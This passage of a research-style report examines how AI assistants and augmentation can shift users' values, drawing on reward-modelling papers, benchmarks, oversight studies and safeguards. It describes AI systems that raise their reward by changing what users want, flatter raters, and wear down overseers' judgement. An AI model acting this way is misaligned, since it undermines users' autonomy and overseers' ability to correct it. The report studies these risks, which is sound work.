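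A partial solution is to have only a random half of each group write the statement. Another set of users and controls could complete the questionnaires only at the end. If users differed from controls more in this set than among the people who answered repeatedly, the repeated questions probably reduced the drift.

Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and revealed its real purpose afterwards. Concealing the purpose is easier to justify for half an hour than for six months of private conversations. Researchers running a longer study could truthfully say that they were examining how assistants affect work, relationships and priorities, without revealing which change they expected. Some participants would still guess, and a few might then watch themselves more closely.

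## How can an AI system be designed not to steer its user's values?

Designers can remove some of the incentives that lead an AI system to change its user's values. But no known training objective prevents unwanted influence in every case while still letting the system help people change in ways they would welcome. Designers therefore also need safeguards that work even if the objective is wrong.

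### Why satisfying people can mean changing them

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which gives each action a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward is the user's satisfaction, the system can increase it by doing more of what the user wants, or by making the user want things that are easier to provide. The second can happen without anyone intending it. If users tend to give better ratings after conversations that lowered their expectations, training will reinforce the behaviour that lowered them.

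*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If the assistant is rewarded for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. It ends up supporting her fast-food habit, and she is truly content, though this outcome might have horrified her at the start. A closed-loop brain stimulator that learned from a patient's mood ratings could go wrong in the same way, because he might give the highest ratings to a setting that made him slightly manic.

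### A model in which preferences can change

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the system acts, the state changes with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the step. In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the version that Carroll and colleagues propose, the user's way of scoring can change too. It has five parts:

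- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as what is in the user's calendar.
- Θ is the set of mental states the user could be in. Each one, written θ, includes everything that affects how she judges events.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the user to mental state θ′, if they are now in s and θ and the system takes action a.
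- Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score that a user in mental state θ gives to a step in which action a takes the world from s to s′.

A single action can therefore change both the calendar and the person who judges it. Because θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, correcting a user's false belief changes θ, as does giving her a new value. The system influences the user if her θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. By this definition, good teachers influence their pupils, and the model doesn't specify which influence is bad.

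Suppose an assistant plans three weeks for Lena, the translator who came to care more about output and less about her friends. A balanced plan doesn't change her preferences, and she scores each week 6, for a total of 18. A work-first plan scores only 2 in the first week, but it changes her preferences, so she scores the next two weeks 10 each, for a total of 22. The same three weeks would score 2, 1 and 1 by her old preferences.

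The plan the system learns to choose depends on which preferences score each week:

| Preferences used for scoring | Balanced plan | Work-first plan | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has that week | 18 | 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 | Work-first |
| Those she started with | 18 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | Balanced |
| Those she ends up with | 18 | 20 + score for first week | Work-first |
| Those she would have had without the system | 18 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | Balanced |

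In the third row, the work-first plan wins unless Lena, with her changed preferences, would rate the first week below −2 in hindsight. The last row assumes that her preferences would have stayed the same without the assistant.

### What each objective costs

A system that scores each week by the preferences Lena has that week can gain by changing them, if it has enough time. This objective still seems fair, since she is the one living through the week, and Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to it. In Lena's case, the work-first plan scores 4 points lower than the alternative in the first week and 4 points higher in each later week, so the plans tie after two weeks and work-first wins from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a permanent change between two sets of preferences. If the new preferences give a higher average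 reward, changing the user scores highest once the system plans far enough ahead.

A system that counted only the first week would choose the balanced plan, 6 to 2. But some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and reduces trust later, so a system has to count later weeks to register the loss. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason. Flattery can also be rewarded within a single conversation, so shortening the planning period would not prevent it.

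Scoring an AI system by its user's final preferences is appealing because it uses hindsight, but it ignores any objection the user has stopped making. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual training of chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them, so a chatbot can get a high rating by flattering or persuading the rater. The resemblance is loose, because raters often judge single answers and need not be the people who later use the chatbot. However, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-ups to potentially distorting conversations, which suggests that users' own ratings have a similar problem.

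Scoring by initial preferences protects Lena in the example, but it can hold people to preferences they no longer have. Suppose a book contract would have changed her priorities in the second week even without the system, and she would then give a balanced week only 5. If the system scores plans by the preferences she would have had without it, the work-first plan gets 22 and the balanced plan 16, so the system adapts to her new priorities. Scoring by her initial preferences would still favor the balanced plan, although she no longer wants it.

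In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. It keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it draws him back in. Asking him about his preferences again every few months might not help, because the system may have kept him believing the theories and wanting more of them.

An assistant that acts on a user's initial preferences can even push the user away from them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and keeps encouraging him even though he now hates being one.

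Designers could score a system's actions by the preferences its user would have had without it. This allows the user's preferences to change over time, but nobody can observe how the user would have developed. It also gives the system no credit for helping someone develop better than they would have without it. If a man would have kept gambling, the system would judge its help by a gambler's preferences.

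Carroll and colleagues consider four other objectives. One allows only plans that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been, which in most of their examples means doing nothing. Another lets designers pick one set of preferences as the correct one but provides no method for choosing it. A third counts only the immediate reward, which doesn't solve the problem of clickbait.

The fourth approach, and the most promising, accepts a plan only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. It then rules out any plan if another accepted plan is better by some of those preferences and worse by none, and chooses from the rest. This would allow therapy that the patient would welcome both before and after it changed him. For Bob, though, only inaction passes, because he would want opposite things as a believer and as a sceptic.

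All these examples are small and constructed. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. They also assume that the system knows the user's preferences perfectly, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice.

### Constructive Alignment and its five constraints

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and try to limit that influence. Their proposed system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five constraints:

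- Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system may cause between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she may be with what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
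- Epistemic integrity forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants.

Reflective endorsement relies on final preferences, so a self-ratifying change, which also alters the standards the user judges it by, can pass. The changed Lena, for example, gives her weeks 10 out of 10 and has no complaint. One of the other constraints would have to rule out such a change.

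Measuring inner coherence probably wouldn't keep an AI from steering Lena's values. Once she no longer values her Thursdays with friends, she is less torn than when she was working and missing Ruth. The formula counts conflict during the change, but adds it up over time, so a quick change may score better than a slow one.

Epistemic integrity would catch the change only if it involved a factual mistake, for example if leaving Ruth out of the weekly plan led Lena to believe that Ruth didn't mind. Empowerment might protect her friendships as an option worth keeping. However, Kanwal and Tran give no formula for empowerment, and its protection weakens as the system becomes more confident about what she wants, which happens easily with someone who only wants to work.

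Bounded influence is the best safeguard here because it doesn't depend on Lena's approval. Kanwal and Tran describe one part of it as a limit on how fast preferences may change, but the formula limits the gap between her preferences and the baseline at any one time. This is better for Lena because a year of tiny shifts would eventually exceed that limit, whereas a limit on speed alone would allow them. But the formula would also allow a sudden jump that stopped just short of the limit.

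The formula also compares average preferences across possible outcomes. If the system were equally likely to push Lena towards work or towards her friends, the two effects could cancel out and the measured influence would be zero.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how large the limits should be, how to measure the gap and which baseline to use. They acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change. A second endorsement test, using the preferences a person had at the start, would flag Lena's case directly. Failing this test should only raise a warning, because Scrooge's change for the better would fail it too.

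### Making agency a separate goal

An earlier proposal focused on preserving people's options. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argued that it isn't enough for AI to do what people intend, because AI can change their intentions. They wanted designers to score an AI's effect on agency separately from its success at the task. In their formula, a person's agency is the total value of the goals open to her, and if a goal loses value, the system multiplies its remaining value by a penalty weight.

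The formula doesn't work as intended. Suppose Lena's novel and her friendships are each worth 5, and a plan raises the novel to 11 but reduces the friendships to 0. The penalty weight multiplies zero, so it has no effect, and the total rises from 10 to 11. Penalising the size of the loss would fix this.

Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person who repeatedly chose among four options that were equally rewarding in the long run, while random influences changed how much the person valued each one. Without an AI, the person kept choosing a mixture of options over 10,000 steps. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it estimated the person valued most, and each recommendation made that option slightly more attractive. This effect was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person ended up choosing a single option.

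Such a small nudge can matter because random influences largely cancel out, while nudges that always favour the same option accumulate. After 10,000 steps, the nudges add up to 50 times the size of a single random influence, and the random influences typically add up to about 100 times that size (the square root of 10,000). Basing the AI's recommendations only on the person's initial values reduced the effect but did not remove it. The simulation leaves out boredom and pushback from friends, so it shows how narrowing could happen without establishing that it will.

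More recent work has tried to give AI systems a better record of what people value. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a ranking of someone's preferences doesn't include the reasons for them. If Lena puts her career ahead of her friends, the ranking is the same whether she chose to or gave in to pressure. They propose assistants that record values in a form the user can inspect and dispute. If Lena asked for help with healthy living, the assistant would find out whether she cared about enjoying exercise or about her test results. They acknowledge that researchers still need a reliable way to distinguish real help with such questions from subtle manipulation.

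### How current models treat their users' agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested assistants on six behaviours related to agency, using language models to simulate users' questions and grade the answers. Support for agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, the behaviour most relevant to this section, so a good average score can coexist with a poor score on that behaviour. More capable models did not consistently score better.

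In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, scoring ten models on 809 criteria in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. One language model played the user and tried to make the assistant fail, and another judged the result. On agency and purpose, the assistants showed the desired behaviour in 56.0% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 43.9%, compared with 68.7% and 53.1% across all topics. On a set of criteria about giving people information without making their decisions for them, the figures were 47.1% and 25.6%.

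In one conversation, a simulated user was choosing between a stable job with few prospects and a better one far from family and friends. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra first asked useful questions and offered a way to compare the jobs. When the user demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." When challenged, it admitted that it had sounded too certain. The benchmark counts the instruction as a failure, but a user may reasonably want a straight answer, and the false certainty was the more serious fault.

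Archiwaranguprok and colleagues caution that these are stress tests, so the failure rates don't show how often assistants behave this way in ordinary use. They measured the assistants' behaviour, not its effect on anyone's autonomy, and six turns are too few to show slow changes in beliefs or dependence. They tested models through programming interfaces, and finished products may behave differently. Some models may have recognised that they were being tested. All ten models failed every test for harmful behaviour in the set of criteria about taking over the user's planning, and the researchers want to check the scoring before attributing those failures to the models.

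The judge is another reason for caution. It agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases, but that comparison covered only four criteria. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and the two GPT-5.6 models had the best overall scores. Repeating the test with a judge from another company would show whether the choice of judge affected the ranking.

### What designers can do now

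Designers can start by not rewarding engagement, such as time spent in the app or the number of messages. They have to change the reward itself. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that telling models about an incentive, such as that user satisfaction was their main measure of success, made no difference in any of the four tasks where researchers tried it. Telling an assistant that engagement doesn't count may be just as ineffective if training has already rewarded engagement.

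Optimizing for satisfaction instead of engagement isn't enough, because Lena is very satisfied after she changes. Developers could also ask users for a rating after a week without the assistant, and compare what they want then with what they said they wanted at the start. The answers would help developers spot problems, but if developers trained the system on them, it might learn to influence those answers too.

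Designers can also make alternatives visible. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design proposal for AI in virtual and augmented reality, recommends that systems show their reasoning and uncertainty, adapt their help as users develop, and let users refuse or reverse the systems' actions. In one example, a calendar highlights recovery weeks and asks for confirmation before the user gives up a rest day. Lena's assistant could similarly show her a week with Thursday free beside one with Thursday full, and state how many more pages the full week would allow.

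People who wrote with a biased assistant changed their opinions even though they could reject every suggestion, so the right to refuse is not enough by itself to prevent steering. It may help if the assistant asks Lena what she wants from the week and only then shows her a plan. Researchers could test this by randomly varying whether the question or the plan comes first.

Finally, designers can limit the assistant's influence over values the user has named as important. Mitelut and colleagues suggested building such limits into AI systems. Lena could write in January that her friends matter to her, and the assistant could not then drop them from her plans without asking, or argue against seeing them unless she wanted its opinion. If the share of its plans that included friends fell by half, it would have to tell her.

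Lena should write the list without the assistant's help. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which, through long interaction, a system's objectives become part of what its user wants. If the assistant had suggested the list, protecting it might only preserve the assistant's earlier influence. The paper also warns that a model that knows someone's values can tailor its persuasion to them, so the company shouldn't be able to use the list for advertising or to sell her a subscription.

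These limits should restrict the assistant, not Lena. If she talks to a colleague, thinks it over and decides she would rather work on Thursdays, she can change the list herself, and the assistant should plan her week around the new list.

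## Why would value drift in augmented people matter for the long-term future?

Some people hope augmentation will let humans keep up with AI and continue to decide what happens to the world. But if augmentation changes its users' values, they could stay in charge and no longer protect what others were counting on them to protect. Nobody has observed this on a large scale, so the case for worrying about it rests mostly on argument and some simple arithmetic.

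### Keeping up with AI

According to Vance, Neuralink founder Elon Musk expects humans and machines to become one, a moment people in Silicon Valley call "the Merge". A person joined to an AI would share its abilities, so humanity could not fall behind AI. *Biological superintelligence* similarly proposes brain implants and software copies of human brains as a route to safe AI.

Another proposal is human intelligence amplification, which would make living people or future children much more intelligent. *HIA and X-risk part 2* discusses gains of 30 to 50 IQ points and describes reproductive genetics as the most feasible method. This method would not require anyone to think with the help of an AI system, but it raises the same question about what the enhanced people would value.

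*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that smarter people would make AI less likely to wipe out humanity. Humanity may get only one attempt at building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), so researchers would have to solve the problem in advance instead of learning from failures. Nobody knows how to do this yet. Smarter researchers might work it out, or see the danger clearly enough to stop. The essay assumes that AGI built without a solution would kill everyone, so readers who doubt this will find its proposal less urgent.

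Enhancement may also come too late. A reply to *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher. In the discussion of *We have to Upgrade*, a critic expects enhanced people to keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most, because AI would improve rapidly while brains stayed much the same. If AI's abilities doubled every year, even an implant that made its user eight times as capable would gain her only three years. The critic accepts that enhancement could still help people make better decisions early on.

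### A human in charge, with different values

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares three ways for people to keep up with AI: a brain-machine interface, extra brain tissue grown from stem cells (a brain organoid), and both together. Kitamura assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially and that people accept only as much augmentation as they need to compete.

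An interface can add unlimited computing power, but Kitamura assumes that the thinking that makes consent valid must happen in the user's own brain. The brain can exchange only so much information with a machine, however powerful the machine is, and this limits what the user can authentically agree to. Once AI passes that limit, an interface alone is no longer enough. An organoid raises the limit because Kitamura's model includes it in the brain, but Kitamura assumes that a larger organoid is a greater threat to the user's identity. Kitamura therefore favours combining an interface with an organoid, which provides the same total power with a smaller organoid.

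This advantage may not last. If authentic consent depends on the amount of brain tissue, the organoid must keep growing for as long as AI improves, and the threat to identity grows with it. The model also measures identity risk only by the size of the organoid, so it sets the risk of any interface at zero, even one that slowly changes its user's values.

Suppose Lena, the translator, joins a public panel that decides how society should use the wealth AI creates. In January, she would have argued for shorter working hours. By December, her assistant has made her much better at analysing forecasts, and she votes for more production instead. The panel still has a human member, but she no longer defends the values people wanted a human to represent.

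*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists possible objections to amplification, not all of which its author accepts. One is that raising IQ could make people more capable without making them wiser. Similarly, a three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would be dangerous without an adult's self-control.

Some writers on AI safety also suspect that human values are reliable only in familiar circumstances. An image classifier can recognise ordinary photographs but fail on one with a few carefully chosen changes. Similarly, people might judge ordinary choices well but respond unreliably to powers nobody has had before. An AI trying to work out what its user most wanted could find a moral argument that was wrong but irresistible. Someone else's AI could search for such an argument on purpose. The attacker can easily check whether the target has changed her mind, while an AI defending her must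 first distinguish manipulation from useful information.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more optimistic. It argues that people can observe their own minds and guide how their values drift, and that values become more stable with introspection. Practicing introspection might help, but most people who wrote with a biased assistant denied that it had influenced them, so ordinary introspection is weak protection.

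### Overseers who rely on AI

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Agents produce more than a person can check, and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. People who leave a task to software also lose practice at it, so they are less prepared to take over when the software fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Training could make these problems worse. If developers treat hasty approvals as a sign of success, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

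The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite mostly concerns attention, skill and critical thinking, and some of it is self-reported. Overseers' values could suffer in a similar way if they also asked an AI what matters. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 decisions go against the public's values. An overseer with an independent view might stop nine of them. But if her assistant runs on the same model as the agent and has led her to find eight of the ten acceptable, she will stop at most two, even if she is as attentive and skilled as ever.

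Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to follow as they happen. They also respond to the objection that better-trained AI won't need oversight, arguing that this training often relies on human approval, so it would be affected by the same weakened judgement.

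Several of their remedies could also help protect values. Overseers could record their own decisions before seeing the agent's, regularly work without AI, and review output that contains planted errors. Some of these errors could be choices that violate standards the overseers wrote down before they started using an assistant.

### The cost of declining

Lena could refuse the assistant, but if she keeps her Thursdays free, she will deliver fewer pages and lose some clients. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines an extreme version of this pressure. People have become uploads, software copies of human minds, and buy specialised modules for arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives. More efficient uploads outcompete those who prefer to do their own thinking. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so uploads also face pressure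 to become alike. The result could be a rich society in which nobody is conscious.

Bostrom argues that past progress gives little reason to trust that evolution will keep leading to a good outcome, though he doesn't predict a bad one. He also points out that people can be outcompeted without dying out. Suppose people who delegate most of their decisions own a tenth of all wealth, and their wealth grows 3% a year faster than everyone else's. After a century they would own about two-thirds of it, even if nobody else had become poorer.

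*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares people who shed human traits to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA that lost parts it no longer needed in a laboratory and then outcompeted the original strands. The essay's warning is that "If you don't do it, then someone else will." A comment on *Varieties of doom* concludes that unmodified humans cannot compete, which leaves a choice between "weird transhumans or weird AI".

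That conclusion assumes that the rules of competition are fixed, but laws can change them. For example, a law that closes shops on Sundays removes the advantage of opening then. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy friendship, art and play. But a country that did this alone might fall behind its rivals, so he thinks only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. It could be a democratic world government, or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. However, if the singleton's values drifted, no rival could correct it.

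Competition also penalises only some values. Lena loses work by keeping her evenings free, but her honesty with clients probably brings her some. The values most at risk are those that take time or money and earn nothing in return.

### When everyone drifts together

Individual changes in values largely cancel out across a large population, but a shared change does not. Each person's shift has two parts:

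Person's shift = shared shift + individual shift

Suppose the individual shifts are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of the value across the population. The average individual shift in a group of n people will typically be about 0.5 ÷ √n from zero. Now suppose everyone uses the same model, which adds a shared shift of 0.05.

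| Number of people | Typical average of individual shifts | Shared shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 0.00002 | 0.05 |

A shift of 0.05 standard deviations would be too small to notice in any one person. But if a population was evenly split on a question and its views were normally distributed, the shift would change the split to 52 to 48. Among 1.2 billion users, about 24 million would change sides. The effect is proportionally larger at the extremes, where the share of people more than three standard deviations above the original average would rise by about 18%, from one in 740 to one in 630.

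Small shifts can also accumulate. If the model moved everyone by 0.05 standard deviations in the same direction each year, the total after 20 years would be one standard deviation. About 84% of people would then hold the value more strongly than the average person did at the start. If the direction varied at random from year to year, the total would typically be about 0.22 standard deviations.

Researchers could easily miss the first year's shift. A six-month study with 275 people in each group can detect a drift of 0.2, but it would need about 4,400 in each group to detect a drift of 0.05.

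The figure of 0.05 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured a shared drift of this kind. Competing assistants might shift people's values in different directions, and friends, schools and newspapers would still influence them. But companies train their models on overlapping text and in similar ways, so switching to another assistant might not remove a bias they share.

If only a few augmented people are in charge, the group could drift a long way by chance. With nine people, the average of the individual shifts would typically be about 0.17, more than three times the shared shift. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that the first people to benefit from amplification could form a close community, make the same mistakes and check each other less. Society might also trust them too much.

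### Why keep today's values?

Values have always changed, sometimes for the better. Fixing humanity's values in 1700 would have preserved a widespread acceptance of slavery. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one, given humanity's moral record. They also discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that give us reason to doubt those values.

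Value drift isn't bad in itself, but its cause matters. The abolition of slavery followed decades of argument, revolt and testimony from people who had been enslaved, which gave others reasons to change their minds. A bias in an assistant's training may have no connection with what is right. It could improve people's values by luck, as other accidents have, but that is a poor reason to let it continue.

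Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that people often prefer the status quo merely because it is the status quo. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. About 60% of each group preferred its existing combination of price and reliability, and only about 6% preferred the other group's.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is for people who think that increasing something, such as human intelligence, would have bad consequences. Unless they think decreasing it would be better, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. A good explanation could be that evolution may have found the best level, or that changing it may be too disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord think that no such explanation works for intelligence. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to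 human cognitive enhancement* (2016) argues that they overlook a way to meet the challenge, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that a rapid increase in people's abilities could leave institutions less able to regulate dangerous technology, because they have adapted to people's present abilities. Bostrom and Ord point out that the disruption of a transition happens only once, while the benefits are permanent. That argument works for disruptions like rewriting school curricula, but not if the transition leads to a catastrophe.

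Bostrom and Ord apply the test to intelligence, but it works less well for values. In January, Lena would have thought it a mistake to care less about her friends, or to care so much about them that she never finished a book. If asked why her present balance was best, she could say it was best by her own values, but Scrooge could have defended his miserliness the same way. People can judge the effects of higher intelligence by a standard other than their present intelligence, but they judge a change of values by the values they already have.

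Their double reversal test is more helpful. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy offsets the damage. Years later, the poison begins to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

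One can construct a similar case for values. Suppose a long recession is making people think of little but work, and a new feature in their assistants offsets this by strengthening their attachment to friends. When the recession ends, that attachment will rise above today's level unless they turn the feature off. They still have today's values when they decide, so the rise cannot yet have influenced their judgment. If they would leave the feature on, today's level of attachment is probably not the best, even by today's standards.

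However, even if some change in a person's values would be an improvement, drift will not necessarily produce that change. If Lena ought to care a little more about her friends, an assistant that leads her to care less has changed her values for the worse.

Perhaps drift should be judged against what people would value if they were wiser and better informed, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single set of such values. A person might reach different conclusions after ten years of reflecting alone than after ten years of arguing with a friend, and there may be no fact about which conclusions are really theirs.

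### Preserving values or the capacity to revise them

Preserving values means keeping what people care about roughly as it is, while preserving the capacity to revise them means keeping the conditions that let people notice and correct mistakes, such as accurate information, people who disagree, and the power to reverse decisions. If an augmented person comes to care more about output, that change is itself a loss if the aim is to preserve values. If the aim is to preserve the capacity to revise them, there is a loss only if the person can no longer properly reconsider.

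Bostrom comes closest to defending particular values. He wants the future to contain conscious beings who enjoy things such as friendship, humour and art for their own sake. But he also thinks a static society without individual experimentation would be undesirable. His singleton could allow novelty and intervene if something went wrong. Bostrom and Ord defend neither aim directly, though they deny that the present state deserves special protection.

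Dale and Saad's doubts about present values and Carlsmith's doubt about a single ideal are both reasons to preserve people's capacity to revise their values. Mitchell and colleagues defend one part of that capacity, the independent judgement of people who oversee AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* predicts that greater intelligence will strengthen the capacity to revise values, because working out better ones is a difficult intellectual task. Kitamura's model gives weight both to keeping current values and to being able to revise them, since it assumes that people want to preserve their identity and their ability to give authentic consent.

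Preserving people's capacity to revise their values seems the better aim, because it protects them from bad drift without committing them to today's mistakes. But people would still have to keep some values, at least caring about honesty and about hearing from people who disagree with them, because without those they would soon lose the capacity to revise the rest.

A society could also approve each small change to its values and end up with values that its earlier members would have hated. It should therefore compare its current values with those it held 20 years ago as well as those it held last year. It need not return to the earlier values, but its members should know how much their values have changed and be able to explain why.

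Shared drift is especially dangerous to this capacity because the people who would have objected can drift too. Lena had Ruth, who remembered what Lena was like in January. If Ruth had used the same assistant all year, she might have been too busy to notice that they no longer met on Thursdays.

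## Which clinical, product and legal safeguards exist, and what do they miss?

Clinics have the most effective safeguards, because a doctor can change a stimulator's settings and see whether the patient changes back. The rules for users and developers of AI assistants mostly deal with single decisions and single replies. Laws protect recordings of brain activity and, in the European Union, ban some kinds of manipulation. None of these safeguards is well suited to cases where an assistant slowly changes what someone cares about without anyone intending it.

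### In the clinic

Hospitals usually assess a candidate's memory, mood and expectations before deep brain stimulation (DBS), and may turn down someone with dementia or severe untreated depression. This screening excludes some people at known risk, but it can't identify everyone who will react badly. Some of Mosley's patients who had no psychiatric history developed psychiatric symptoms after DBS.

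Adjusting the current or moving the electrode afterwards is a better-tested safeguard, and it helped Mosley's patients. It fails when the same current causes both the benefit and the harm, as it did for the Dutch man who had to choose between mania and immobility. Closed-loop devices are harder to correct because their software may have changed its own responses many times since the patient last felt like himself. Hospitals could keep dated copies of the software so they can restore an earlier version.

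Many patients also have a remote control that lets them switch the stimulation off or change it within limits a clinician sets. A man who suspects that the stimulation is making him irritable can try a lower setting for an evening. The remote doesn't help someone who doesn't notice a change, or who enjoys it. If one setting makes a patient slightly manic, he may choose it every time, which is a good reason for the clinician's limits.

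Relatives sometimes notice changes the patient has missed. Hurley's written descriptions from before surgery would give them something to compare with later. But the descriptions only help if someone asks again a year later, and the clinic must still decide what to do if the patient and relatives disagree, as Adrian and his wife did.

These safeguards assume that the patient keeps the device and that someone maintains it. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with neuroprostheses, devices that replace or support a function of the nervous system. Such care might have let Patient R keep her seizure-warning implant, but neither a charter nor dynamic consent provides money for engineers once a device's maker has run out of it. Regulators could require companies, before the first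 operation, to set aside enough money for several years of maintenance. This would protect participants but might prevent some small trials from starting.

### What users can do for themselves

No clinician follows up the users of an AI assistant, so they have to do most of the checking. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, suggest how. Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. They worry about gradual, often unnoticed changes in what people believe, how sure they feel and how much they verify, and they propose simple if–then rules for four moments:

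- Before starting, the user decides whether the system is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner. If the decision will have real consequences, she also consults an independent source.
- During the conversation, if an answer feels unusually smooth or she suddenly feels very sure, she asks for the strongest counterargument. She can also ask for the same content in a different style and compare her reactions.
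- Over days and weeks, she looks for signs that her thinking has narrowed, such as rephrasing the same question again and again. She then pauses, or asks for alternatives and for reasons why her way of framing the question might mislead her.
- Before acting on the assistant's advice, she makes an independent check in proportion to the stakes. For a major decision, she also waits for a minimum period.

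Lopez-Lopez and colleagues offer these rules as a framework and list experiments on them as future research, including whether the benefits last with repeated use. Warnings did not protect people who wrote with a biased autocomplete assistant, but a warning is a weaker test of the idea because it gives people nothing specific to do.

Rules that depend on users sensing an assistant's influence seem the least reliable, because people often miss it. A fixed weekly review doesn't require them to notice anything. Users can also save a standing instruction for the assistant to argue the other side, so they don't have to ask each time.

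The rules also work better for beliefs than for values. Lena, the translator, can check a deadline against a client's email, but she can't look up how much her Thursdays with friends should matter. Her best independent sources are what she wrote in January and people who knew her then, such as Ruth. The rule about waiting before major decisions wouldn't have helped her, because she never made a major decision. She cancelled her Thursdays one at a time, and each time she gave up only a single dinner. A weekly review might have caught this if it had included the question "What have I stopped doing since January?"

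### Developers' rules of conduct

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should treat people. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution forbids Claude to manipulate users by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It treats as a warning sign any influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users toward its own agenda, and says that selective emphasis and omission can be ways of steering. Since October 2025, it has also required models to support users' relationships with other people.

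Lena's assistant would have broken both companies' rules if it had left out her friends to keep her subscribed. But if it left them out only because she had asked for help with deadlines, it had no hidden aim to disclose. The rule about ties with other people comes closest to covering her case, but it is mainly meant to stop people from becoming isolated or relying emotionally on the assistant, and Lena uses hers as a diary.

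Anthropic's constitution also allows reliance on Claude that the user would endorse on reflection. This standard is sensible for someone who wants working code without a programming lesson. But Lena would have objected to her reliance in January and not in December, so the result depends on when she reflects.

Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring how well such rules work over months. HumanAgencyBench predates the January constitution, and ImpactBench's conversations are too short to show slow changes. A model could behave well in every reply and still, over a year, mention deadlines ten times as often as it mentions friends.

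The companies also write and revise these rules themselves. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues warn that researchers can't count on developers to cooperate, because commercial incentives often differ from the public interest. They want the law to give researchers independent access to data, for example through conversations that users donate under privacy protections. They also want companies to be required to report serious anomalies, such as a system that encourages harmful behaviour.

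### Laws about brains and brain data

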